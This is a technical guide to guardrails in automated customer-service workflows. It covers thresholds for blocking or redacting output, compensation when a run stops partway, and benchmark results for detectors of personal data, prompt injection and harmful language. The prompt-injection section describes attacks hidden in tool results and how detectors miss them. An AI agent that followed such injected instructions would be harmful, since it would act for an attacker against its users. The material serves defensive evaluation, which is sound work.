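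| Downstream action | Wrong block | Missed violation | Pass | Review | Block | Redact instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save an internal draft note | $2 | $10 | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% | Card numbers in the text |
| Write a small refund to the database | $5 | $50 | Below 4% | 4% to 60% | Above 60% | Nothing, because the payment needs exact values |
| Send the reply by email | $5 | $200 | Below 1% | 1% to 60% | Above 60% | Card numbers in the body, but not the recipient's address |

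The draft note never goes to a reviewer because a review costs as much as a wrong block.

Costs can also vary within one type of action. Elkan's bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, so its threshold depends on the size of the payment. With the costs in his example, it should refuse a $40 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 26%, and a $4,000 payment if it exceeds about 2.4%. For the retailer, wrongly refunding $4,000 for a $40 kettle would cost $3,960, so review becomes worthwhile when the probability of an error reaches 0.05%. In practice, an employee should review every refund of that size.

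Redaction is usually better than blocking when the detector can isolate the violation and no later step needs the removed value, because a mistaken redaction costs little. If the workflow redacts a harmless order number in an email, the customer still gets the reply, and clearing up the confusion might cost $1. If redaction reliably removes real card numbers, it becomes worthwhile once the probability that the number is a real card number reaches 1/201, or about 0.5%, and it always costs less than a $2 review.

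Blocking is safer than redacting when removing the flagged words doesn't fix the problem. If the workflow has addressed a reply to the wrong customer, the message still reveals another person's name and order after the card number is deleted. Deleting one phrase from a prompt injection may leave enough of it to work.

With separate thresholds, the workflow can treat parts of the same complaint differently. If the refund and the reply each have a 3% chance of containing a violation, the refund goes through while the reply waits for a reviewer. The reviewer may find that the reply promises the wrong amount after the workflow has already written the refund to the database.

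## Why a stopped workflow cannot always be undone: the theory of partial execution

Suppose the guardrail blocks the reply about the broken kettle after the workflow has written the case note to the CRM and recorded a $40 refund in the orders database. Stopping the run leaves both changes in place. Database engineers solved this problem long ago for changes inside a single database, but their solution requires conditions that workflows across several companies' systems rarely meet.

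### How a database takes back a change

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear, a property called atomicity. If the retailer's database sets the refund amount and marks the order as refunded in one transaction, and the second change fails, the database also undoes the first. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes the usual method, in which the database keeps a log of its changes and uses it to restore the earlier values.

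Putting back the old values is safe only if nobody has acted on the new ones. If a second transaction had read the $40 and added it to a payment file, the database would have to cancel that transaction too, along with any others that depended on it. Most databases prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits, when the changes become permanent. This works well for transactions that last a few milliseconds, but if the retailer kept one open for two days while a reviewer considered the reply, every other process that needed the order would have to wait.

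The workflow does not run as a single transaction. The CRM commits the case note and the orders database commits the refund, and neither system can undo the other's change.

### Two-phase commit and why outside services seldom offer it

Two-phase commit extends atomicity to several systems by adding a coordinator. Following the description by Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, the retailer's version would work like this:

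1. The CRM, the orders database and the email service each start their part of the work without making it permanent.
2. The coordinator sends each of them a "prepare" message. A system that can finish its part saves the work and replies that it is prepared. From then on, it can't cancel by itself.
3. If all of them are prepared, the coordinator records a decision to commit and sends it out. If one fails to reply in time, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

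The guardrail could take part as a fourth system that never reports itself prepared if it finds a violation. The note and the refund would then never take effect, which is what the retailer wants.

If the protocol's coordinator crashes after every system has replied "prepared", the systems cannot determine whether the coordinator chose to commit, so they have to wait until someone repairs it. Gray and Lamport's alternative, Paxos Commit, uses several coordinators and continues while a majority of them work, so with three coordinators it can tolerate the loss of one. It needs more messages, and every system involved still has to support it.

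Outside services have little reason to do so. If a CRM vendor did, a retailer's crashed server could leave records locked in the vendor's database. In *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions*, first published in 2007 and later updated, Helland observes that applications often span trust boundaries and different platforms, and that developers rarely attempt such transactions across more than a few computers. He compares the result to an aircraft that needs all its engines to fly, so each extra engine makes it less reliable. If the retailer's three services were each available 99.5% of the time, and their outages were independent, all three would be available only 98.5% of the time. Email is also a poor fit because a mail server can accept or refuse a message but can't put one in the customer's inbox provisionally.

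### Sagas: a compensation for each step

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a chain of separate transactions in which each step commits immediately and has a matching compensation. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, set out the rules formally. If T stands for a step and C for its compensation, a successful saga with n steps runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

A saga that stops after step k runs the compensations in reverse:

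T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

In the retailer's workflow, T₁ writes the note, T₂ sets the refund and T₃ sends the email. If the guardrail blocks the email, the sequence is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, so the workflow takes back the refund and then corrects the note. It works in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the refund cites the case note as its justification, deleting the note first would leave the refund unexplained.

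Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software architects, says that steps need not be undone in reverse order and suggests starting with the system where an inconsistency does the most harm. For the retailer, that also means starting with the refund, because it may soon be paid out.

The last step has no compensation in the original model, because the saga has succeeded once that step commits. The email is well suited to be the last step because it has no true compensation.

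In the original model, a failed step cancels the entire saga. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham also describe a variant in which the saga can finish without steps that are not vital. The retailer should therefore decide in advance whether the email is vital. If a customer with a broken kettle deserves the $40 regardless of the email, the retailer need not take the money back because the email was blocked.

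Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it has started, because cancelling a cancellation makes no sense. No workflow can guarantee this when the CRM might be down while the compensation runs. Microsoft advises recording the compensation's progress, making every step safe to repeat, and alerting a person if repeated attempts fail.

### What compensation does not restore

Suppose the refund field held $0 before the workflow set it to $40, and a colleague then added $10 for return postage, making $50. Restoring the field to $0 would also erase the colleague's $10, while subtracting $40 correctly leaves $10. Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing its result with that of a hypothetical history in which the cancelled transaction never ran but the later ones did.

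However, if the connection fails and the workflow repeats the subtraction, the field falls from $10 to −$30, whereas setting it to $0 twice does no more damage than setting it once. The retailer has to protect the subtraction against repeats or check that the field still contains exactly $40 before resetting it to $0.

Other effects lie outside the field. In an example from Korth and colleagues, a customer returns some goods, but the sale has already triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Cancelling the sale changes neither, so the shop needs a policy on whether to cancel the order and remove the name. The retailer's case note could similarly trigger a CRM automation that books a courier to collect the kettle, and deleting the note wouldn't cancel the booking.

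People also act on unfinished changes. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* lists "dirty reads", in which one process reads data that another is still changing, among the typical problems of sagas. If the customer phones while the refund field shows $40, an employee may confirm the refund. When the compensation later clears the field, the company breaks a promise that the employee made in good faith.

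Copies of the case note also survive in the workflow's run history and perhaps in a nightly export to a reporting system. If the note contained a card number, deleting the note from the CRM leaves the number in those copies.

One remedy is to mark unfinished work. If the workflow saves the refund as "pending" and changes it to "approved" only at the end of the run, the status shows both the payment program and the employee on the phone that the decision isn't final. Microsoft calls this mark a semantic lock. It works only if programs and people check the status before they act on the refund.

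### Four classes of effect

The harm from a late block depends on what the earlier steps did. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tools by whether a later action can undo them and whether software can delay them. In the paper's example, a travel agent holds a refundable flight, books a hotel that charges for cancellation, and sends a confirmation email. The table applies similar classes to the retailer.

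| Class | Example | If the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Refund field, before the payment program reads it | Take the amount back out |
| Reversible at a cost | Courier booking with a $6 cancellation fee | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Holdable until approval | Email waiting in a queue | Discard it |
| Irreversible | Email in the customer's inbox | Send a correction |

An email appears twice because it can be held in the queue without harm but cannot be recalled once it is sent. The refund also changes class, because it is easy to reverse at noon, but after the 6 p.m. payment run the retailer has to ask the customer to return the money.

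A wrong label can make the whole scheme fail. Adding a note to a CRM looks like an ordinary database change, but it is irreversible if the CRM automatically emails the customer whenever someone adds a note. Mohammadi and colleagues list correct labels among the assumptions behind their guarantees.

Holding an action also delays its result. When an email is held in a queue, the agent usually needs only an acknowledgement that the software has queued it. But if the agent has to quote a payment reference in its reply, the payment must happen first, even though a payment, like an email, is hard to reverse.

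### Deriving the order of the steps

Suppose an action costs c to repair, and a later check fails with probability q, making the repair necessary. The expected repair cost is then q × c. Running the check before the action reduces that cost to zero, so the retailer should run every check as soon as its input exists. In a fixed workflow, this means before the first write.

Sometimes a check can run only just before its own step. Call two such steps A and B, let their checks fail independently with probabilities q_A and q_B, and assume that a failure at one step makes the other one wrong. If A runs first, the workflow has to repair A when A's check passes and B's then fails:

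(1 − q_A) × q_B × c_A

If B runs first, the expected repair cost is:

(1 − q_B) × q_A × c_B

Suppose, using invented figures, that step A sets the refund field, with a 1% failure rate and a $3 repair cost, and step B sends the email, with a 3% failure rate and a $50 repair cost. Expected repairs cost about 9 cents per complaint if the refund is set first and about 49 cents if the email is sent first. If the email is irreversible, its repair cost, c_B, is effectively unlimited, so it has to go last as long as the refund's check can fail at all.

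Another reason to send messages last is that they usually report what the other steps did. For example, "We have refunded $40" is true only if the refund has gone through.

The resulting order is:

1. Collect the data and write both drafts.
2. Run every check, and obtain any approval that a check requires.
3. Make the reversible changes, such as the case note and the refund field.
4. Take the irreversible actions, with messages last.

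Microsoft likewise advises architects to place irreversible steps after all critical validations have succeeded. Its saga guide calls the point of no return the pivot. A run that fails before the pivot can go back by compensating for its completed steps, but after the pivot it can only go forward, so the workflow must be able to repeat each remaining step until it succeeds.

A common mistake under this rule is to put a content check after the pivot. Suppose the refund step pays the customer immediately and the workflow then checks and sends the email. The payment is the pivot, so the email has to be a step that will eventually succeed. Retrying can overcome an outage at the email service, but it won't make an unacceptable text acceptable. If the check blocks the email, the run may be unable to finish or be undone, so the retailer should move the check ahead of the payment.

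An early check can also go out of date. For example, a colleague might refund the customer while an approval is pending, so the workflow should read the customer's order again immediately before paying. Nobody can fix an agent's full sequence of steps in advance, but the software can still hold every outgoing message until the run has finished its other work.

### When a timeout hides the outcome

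Even in a well-ordered workflow, it can be unclear whether a step was completed. For example, the workflow may send a refund request to the payment service, wait ten seconds and receive no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may still be in progress, or the service may have paid the refund and lost the connection before confirming it. If the workflow tries again, the customer might be refunded twice, and if it gives up, the customer might receive nothing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate state, in which the outcome is unknown and the workflow should record neither success nor failure.

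Some requests are safe to repeat. Sending "Set the refund field to $40" twice still leaves the field at $40, although a late repeat can overwrite a colleague's correction. Repeating "Pay $40" pays out another $40.

The workflow can attach an idempotency key, such as "refund-order-1182", to requests like the payment. The service records the key when it accepts the request. If the same key arrives again, the service does not make a second payment. In the arrangement Helland describes, it also returns the same reply as before.

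The protection comes from the service, so a workflow can't create it by keeping its own records. It also ends when the service deletes the key. If a service keeps keys for 24 hours and a run that timed out on Friday resumes on Monday, the repeated request looks new and the customer gets a second refund. The retailer has to derive the key from the order and the purpose of the payment, because an agent that invents a new key for each attempt gets no protection.

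A retry with the same key also returns the result of the first request, even if that result has since been undone. Suppose the first request made a payment and an employee then reversed it because it went to the wrong account. The retry returns the original confirmation, although the customer does not have the money. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence that a request ran from evidence that its goal is currently met.

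**Status queries.** The workflow can instead ask the service whether the refund exists. A "yes" is useful, but a "no" can mislead, as in this invented sequence:

- At 0 seconds, the workflow sends the refund request, which the service accepts but processes slowly.
- At 10 seconds, the workflow stops waiting.
- At 12 seconds, it queries the service, which correctly reports no refund.
- At 13 seconds, it sends a second request without a key, and the service pays it at once.
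- At 20 seconds, the service completes the first request, and the customer has two refunds.

A query can also return an outdated answer if it reads from a copy of the data that updates late. Waiting helps only if the delays have known limits. If no request can take effect more than 30 seconds after the workflow sends it, and the query result is never more than 5 seconds old, then a "no" from a query made 35 seconds after sending is reliable. Zhu and colleagues point out that without such limits, a period of inactivity doesn't prove that the request will never take effect.

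The same delay can make it too late to withdraw an approval. If a manager withdraws approval after the payment service has accepted the request, the retailer can stop the payment only if the service checks authority again when it makes the payment or offers a way to cancel.

An outbox addresses a gap between two of the retailer's own steps. If a workflow sets the refund and then crashes before sending the email, it leaves no record that an email was due. With an outbox, the workflow saves the refund and the pending email in the same database transaction, so either both are saved or neither is. A separate program later reads the outbox and sends the messages. Sending a message before the transaction commits is also risky. Helland describes how the transaction can then abort, leaving the system with no record of what caused the message.

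The sending program can still crash after it sends an email but before it marks the entry as sent. When it restarts, it sends the email again, and the recipient gets two copies unless the email service accepts an idempotency key. The outbox therefore prevents lost messages but occasionally causes duplicates. The outbox also cannot put the CRM's data inside the retailer's transaction, though the CRM write can be another outbox entry, with the same risk of a duplicate.

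The outbox can also hold emails for a guardrail. The sending program can skip any entry that hasn't passed the guardrail's check, and a blocked email stays visible with its order number.

### The blocked email, step by step

In the running example, the workflow writes the note and the refund field, and then the guardrail blocks the email. We assume the retailer knows that both writes succeeded.

| Step | State | Possible repair | What remains |
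|---|---|---|---|
| Case note in the CRM | Written | Add a correction, or delete the note | Staff who have read it, automations it triggered, copies in exports and logs |
| Refund field in the database | $40, payable at 6 p.m. | Before 6 p.m., subtract $40; afterwards, ask the customer to return it | Any promise made by phone, and the money if the customer keeps it |
| Email to the customer | Blocked, not sent | Correct and recheck the draft, or have an employee write one | A customer who has heard nothing |

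The retailer can continue without the blocked text, compensate for the two writes, or hand the case to a person. The best choice depends mainly on whether the reason for the block could also mean the refund was wrong.

If the email contained another customer's phone number, the refund is probably right and the workflow should continue. It could send a fixed message, with no text from the model, confirming that the company has received the complaint. If the check found that the order belongs to someone else, the refund is wrong too, and the workflow should compensate before 6 p.m. The right choice is less clear if the email promises $4,000 but the database shows $40, because the model may have misread the order or only written the wrong amount in the email.

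The cost comparison between passing, reviewing and blocking works here too. Let w be the probability that the refund is wrong, given the reason for the block. Suppose a wrong refund loses $40, withdrawing a correct one costs $15 in further complaints, and an employee who always decides correctly costs $4. The expected costs are then:

- Continue: 40w
- Compensate: 15(1 − w)
- Hand over: 4

Continuing is cheapest when w is below 10%, and compensating is cheapest when w is above about 73%. Between those values, the case should go to a person. For a $400 refund, the workflow should continue only when w is below 1%.

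Microsoft also treats compensation as a last resort. In its travel example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the customer should make that decision. Compensation is also risky because the request to clear the refund can time out like any other, adding a second unknown outcome to the first problem.

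A handover works only if the employee knows what has already happened. Zhu and colleagues say it should include the requests made, the effects known to have occurred, the outcomes still in doubt, the work that remains and the actions the person may take. In the kettle example, that means the note's number, the $40 in the refund field, the reason for the block and the 6 p.m. deadline. An alert that contains only "guardrail failed" might lead the employee to restart the workflow, which would write a second note.

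The deadline also runs while the case waits. If the alert arrives at 5:50 and nobody opens it until morning, the retailer will have paid the refund without anyone deciding to. The workflow should therefore put the refund on hold before it sends the alert, and confirm the hold took effect.

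## Tests of the detectors: personal data, prompt injection and harmful language

The calculations so far used invented error rates. Researchers have measured real rates for many detectors, and the same product can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. A retailer that chooses a detector from a single ranking could get one that blocks ordinary order records.

### What the scores measure

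Many tests combine recall (the share of violations caught) and precision (the share of flags that are real) into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the retailer's example cut the daily cost of errors from $10,000 to $1,995, but its 90% recall and 18% precision give it an F1 of only about 0.31 out of 1. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while the retailer considers a miss 40 times as bad as a false alarm, so F1 may rank detectors in the wrong order for this retailer.

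Tests of personal-data detectors also differ in what they count as a find. If a detector marks only the first twelve digits of a card number, an exact-match rule counts a miss and a partial-match rule counts a success. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) scored the same outputs both ways. Privacy Filter, OpenAI's model for finding personal data, had an F1 of 0.51 with partial matches and 0.17 with exact ones. A partial match is enough to block a whole case note, but a step that redacts only the marked text might leave the last four digits in the CRM.

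### Personal data

Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio uses pattern rules to find emails and card numbers, and a trained model to find names. A general language model can also find these from written instructions.

Comprehend matters most to a Zapier customer. Larson and Leach (2026) tested it in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* on 1,773 real business documents, including résumés, invoices and employment forms, in which human annotators had already marked the sensitive data. Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a US social security number, Google's detector 93%, Comprehend 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. The fixed format of these numbers probably helped Presidio's patterns. Most of the documents are scans of old tobacco company papers, so errors in converting them to text may have caused some of the misses. These figures don't measure false alarms.

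The annotators recorded eleven types of personal data. All four products could detect only two of these types, social security numbers and ages, and seven types had no detector in any product. The products' address detectors did not distinguish a person's home from an employer's office. A retailer that blocked every address would also block notes that mention its own warehouse.

In the tests on clinical text in *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (2025), Amazon's service found more of the contact details than GPT-4o (72% versus 53%) but fewer of the identification numbers (86% versus 92%).

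Customer messages are less tidy than most of this material. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *DialogPII* that most research on removing personal data has used medical documents, whereas spoken conversations contain fragments, interruptions and unguarded disclosures. Their invented dialogues cover 11 languages and include customer support.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, used the test data closest to the retailer's complaints, a customer-support dataset in several languages. Privacy Filter scored an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 in English, French, German and Spanish, and Presidio scored 0.37 to 0.43. GPT-4o, tested only in English, scored 0.42. In English, Privacy Filter found 84% of the personal data, but fewer than half of its flags were correct.

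Privacy Filter's performance varied widely by type of data. In the same English messages, its F1 was 0.98 for email addresses, 0.92 for phone numbers and 0.86 for account numbers, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Uppala attributes this to format, since email addresses look much the same everywhere and names do not. The retailer's plan to screen for card and bank details but not names therefore fits what the detector does well.

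Dates are a common source of false alarms. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every sensitive date, but only 13% of the dates and times it marked were sensitive. In *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), Presidio failed to distinguish "Black Friday" from a sensitive date. In the same comparison, Comprehend missed email addresses inside web links, so a customer's email address could go undetected in a copied link.

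The wording around a value also affects whether a detector finds it. OpenAI tested its own Privacy Filter on phone numbers in simple sentences (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). Recall was 92% when the words identifying the number came before it, 57% when they came after it, and 32% when the message contained only the number. A phone number is therefore hard to detect when a customer answers "What's your number?" with only digits. A case note that a model writes as "Phone: 555 0142" should be easier to check than the email it came from. When the test messages spelled out digits as words, recall across the data types tested was 67%.

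Language models are better at finding partial values and information that has no fixed format. Presidio found 2% of partial values, such as the last four digits of a social security number, in Vats and colleagues' invented records in 25 languages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. In the most sensitive category, which includes religion and health, Presidio found 7% of the information and Claude found 77%. The researchers caution that generated text may express such facts more clearly than real people do.

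A detector can also find a value but mislabel it. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a German message containing a card number that one model labelled as a tax number and another as a phone number. If the retailer's workflow blocks card numbers but allows phone numbers, the second mistake would let the card number into the CRM.

Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, compared their own small detector with larger ones. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. Their detector found 100% of card, social security and tax numbers in English and 98% in French, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's detector found 66% in English and 41% in Hindi.

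Privacy Filter's results for other scripts differ widely between tests. Uppala reports an F1 of 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Persian, while de Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI report about 0.9 in Russian and Arabic. Uppala's figures cover only people's names in general text, and OpenAI's come from synthetic examples containing several types of personal data. Neither set is a good estimate of how the filter would perform on a complaint written in Ukrainian.

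A detector's score can change with the definition of a violation. Hsu and Berlin scored their detector against two sets of labels for the same texts, and its recall for social security numbers was 24% with the original labels and 92% with their own. The original labels counted many numbers that nothing in the sentence identified as social security numbers. Hsu and Berlin's labels, which a language model made by following their written definitions, generally required some context. Their detector had been trained on labels of the same kind, which gave it an advantage on that set.

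### Prompt injection

Prompt injection detectors have to let a great deal of harmless text through. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, at a threshold where it caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless text. The researchers judged that false alarm rate too high for practical use.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on text that tools return to an agent. To get harmless examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and recorded the results. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for an airline and a retailer. Liu then placed attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled any result that changed as an attack. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains attacks in emails, tables and answers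 about code.

The table shows five of the detectors. It lists false alarms at each detector's default threshold, and detection rates at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms on each benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
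| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard leads on BIPIA but misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. Liu found more than a thousand BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than attacks that weren't in the data. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool results with hidden instructions, and it did best on both sets of agent tasks.

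PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless results in AgentDojo, but it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks because each task used several results. It flagged, for example, a confirmation that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails but two-thirds of the customer-service results, so error rates on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem.

Some harmless messages, such as a customer's "please ignore my previous email", look like attacks because they use the same words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Llama Guard 4's rose from zero to 2.7%. The retailer's test sample should include such messages.

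*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested closed commercial services, which Liu's test did not include. One of them was Bedrock, which Zapier uses. Bedrock's F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 on five sets of attacks, and were 0.98 and 0.11 on two sets of harmless prompts. The low score suggests that Bedrock flagged most of the prompts in that set. Azure scored above 0.99 on both harmless sets but almost zero on one set of attacks. A service's results depend on its settings, and Zapier's settings may differ from those in the test.

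Newer language models are strong detectors, but a small specialised model can beat most of them. On web pages in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of roughly 85 out of 100 and wrongly flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages. A small detector trained for the task had an F1 of 93 to 98 and wrongly flagged 1% to 7%. Among the general models, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on all three text versions of the pages.

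In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction in the same test, that model recognised the attack when asked only to detect it. This is a reason to run a separate check even when it uses the same model as the agent.

*WAInjectBench* (2025) found that combining several detectors produced a false-positive rate close to the theoretical maximum, the sum of their separate rates, because the detectors tended to flag different harmless texts. The combination also caught more attacks in some categories than the best single detector.

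Attackers who adapt to a particular detector lower its measured performance, so these detection rates are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

### Harmful language

Detectors for harmful language also differ in the errors they make. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 open guard models, which are language models trained to classify harmful text. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The ShieldGemma models flagged safe content far more often than they missed harmful content. Yet in *Safety Reconstructed*, ShieldGemma flagged none of the harmless prompts that contained trigger words associated with prompt injection.

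False-alarm rates can be much lower on ordinary requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on harmless prompts. At those rates, 10,000 harmless prompts would produce about 220 false alarms from OpenAI's service and 10 from Llama Guard 4.

Customer complaints contain several kinds of text that confuse these detectors. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sorted the errors of commercial moderation services into categories. The services wrongly flagged some comments that criticised someone else's hateful statement, used profanity for emphasis, reclaimed a slur or were written in a dialect such as African American English. They also missed some hate expressed through jokes, sarcasm or positive phrases.

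A customer who writes "your driver called me a stupid cow" is quoting an insult to complain about it. A detector that reacts mainly to the words could send this message to the queue for abusive customers, when it should reach a manager quickly. "What a charming driver, he clearly loves foreigners" contains no insulting word, so a detector might pass it. The categories in *Lost in Moderation* concern hate speech, so they don't show how often either mistake would happen in a complaints inbox. The retailer can find out by labelling quoted abuse, sarcasm and dialect separately in its own sample.

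### Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

A model's average calibration error can hide a much larger error on harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy for several language models used as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 37 percentage points, but the gap was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. It flagged many harmless texts with high confidence, so raising the confidence threshold would probably remove few of its false alarms. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest average gap, 13 points, but it also missed more harmful items than any other model.

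*Safety-Flag* also found that, for every model, a confidence rating stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was a better-calibrated score than the probability the model assigned to its answer. However, the ratings are coarser than the probabilities.

A guardrail that reasons before answering may have no useful score threshold. Na found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one. Limiting false positives to 1% cut the model's recall to about a tenth of its previous level.

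*Hardening x402* (2026) reports that Presidio's scores are weights assigned by each of its recognisers, not probabilities, and that a pattern match receives 0.85 or 1.0 depending on a checksum, a calculation that catches mistyped numbers.

### Delay and running cost

Most detectors are faster than the 800 ms check in the earlier timeline. *Opir* (2026) timed small classifiers for harmful content and a much larger guard model on texts of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 700 to 800 English words. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) measured a guardrail under production-style traffic, and *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) timed commercial and open-source tools. The table lists their results alongside those from tests described above.

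| Detector | Typical delay per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers for harmful content | 9 to 26 ms | *Opir* |
| Guard model with 8 billion parameters | 98 ms | *Opir* |
| Small personal-data detector | 20 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 174 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| Allow-or-block guardrail under load | 19 to 25 ms | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Amazon Bedrock | About 200 ms | *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* |
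| Azure Prompt Shield | About 350 ms | *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* |
| Vigil, with added context | 2.6 seconds | *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* |

The tests used different hardware and texts, so small differences in delay mean little. Some checks also take much longer than the median. In *Persona Guardrail*, one in ten took about 60 ms or longer, roughly three times the median. Most of these detectors would respond within Copilot Studio's one-second limit, but Vigil would not. Another tool, Rebuff, took three to five minutes per prompt in one test and timed out.

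These tests measured speed, which gives a rough idea of computing cost. On one graphics processor, Hsu and Berlin's detector handled about 60 texts a second and Privacy Filter about 6. The retailer in the earlier example produces 10,000 outputs a day, which would take the first detector less than three minutes and the second about 28 minutes. The computing cost of either would probably be small compared with the $488 a day that the retailer spends reviewing flagged outputs.

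### Testing a detector on one's own outputs

A benchmark is more useful for ruling out a detector than for predicting how many violations it will catch. In Liu's tests, detectors with many false alarms on one set of agent tasks usually had many on the other, but their ranking by attacks caught on one set was a poor guide to their ranking on the other. A retailer could reasonably drop ProtectAI v2 based on the false-alarm results. Horizon-Labs caught every attack in τ-bench, but Liu had put all of those attacks in product names, so the retailer couldn't assume the detector would catch every attack in the retailer's own product data.

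The retailer's own test should start with a written definition of a violation that makes clear, for example, whether a note saying "card ending 1111" counts. Two employees should then independently label some of the same outputs, because frequent disagreement means the definition is unclear. Even with written rules, Vats and colleagues' annotators agreed on the sensitivity of an item only 90.5% of the time.

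The sample needs both harmless outputs and violations, which are best collected separately. A random selection of recent outputs gives a fair false-positive rate. But if 0.5% of outputs contain a violation, the retailer would have to label about 20,000 outputs to find 100 violations. It is quicker to collect violations from past incidents and to add invented card numbers to copies of real case notes. The retailer can't measure precision directly on this mixture and has to calculate it with the earlier formula.

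Invented card numbers in test data should pass the same checksum as real ones. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, although it has a rule for them. The numbers may have been invalid, in which case the result is little evidence of how well Presidio detects real ones.

The number of examples determines how precise the estimate is. For an error rate or recall of p measured on n independent examples, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

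1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a detector catches 90% of the violations in the sample, its true recall probably lies in these ranges:

| Violations in the sample | Likely range for recall |
|---|---|
| 50 | 82% to 98% |
| 100 | 84% to 96% |
| 200 | 86% to 94% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |

Liu's results are similarly uncertain. From 97 tasks, Liu estimated that ProtectAI v2 would stop 69% of them, with a range of 60% to 78%. The retailer could identify and reject a poor detector by testing it on 100 to 200 violations of each important type. With about 1,000 harmless outputs, it could measure a 2% false-positive rate to within roughly one percentage point. It would need samples of this size for each language it wants to assess separately, and 100 copies of one template with different card numbers would be far less informative than 100 different notes.

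Even a detector that catches all 60 violations in a sample could miss up to 5% of violations in use. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%, the retailer would need to test it on about 300 violations and find no misses.

The recall a detector needs depends on the harm a miss can do. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) calculated that protecting people in a set of search queries needed 88% recall under one set of assumptions, and 97.6% when the calculation also required verifying possible matches with real people. A sample of 50 violations is too small to reliably distinguish a detector that reaches 97.6% from one that falls a few points short.

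If no detector is good enough, the labelled examples can also be used to train a better one. On Uppala's French, German and Spanish support messages, a general model trained on 100 labelled examples scored an F1 of 0.76 to 0.83, higher than Privacy Filter. Uppala scored the trained model more leniently, counting any overlap as a match, so the real improvement may be smaller. The retailer should train the detector and set its threshold on one part of the sample and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise, the error rates will partly reflect how well the detector fits examples it has already seen.

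## Experiments on checking actions before they run

An agent can attempt a forbidden refund while writing a harmless reply, so some checks examine the tool call instead of the reply. They compare the call's values with the order record and with what the agent has already done. If a check blocks the call, the agent may correct it, repeat it or give up, so an experiment has to measure whether the whole task succeeded as well as whether the check stopped the violation.

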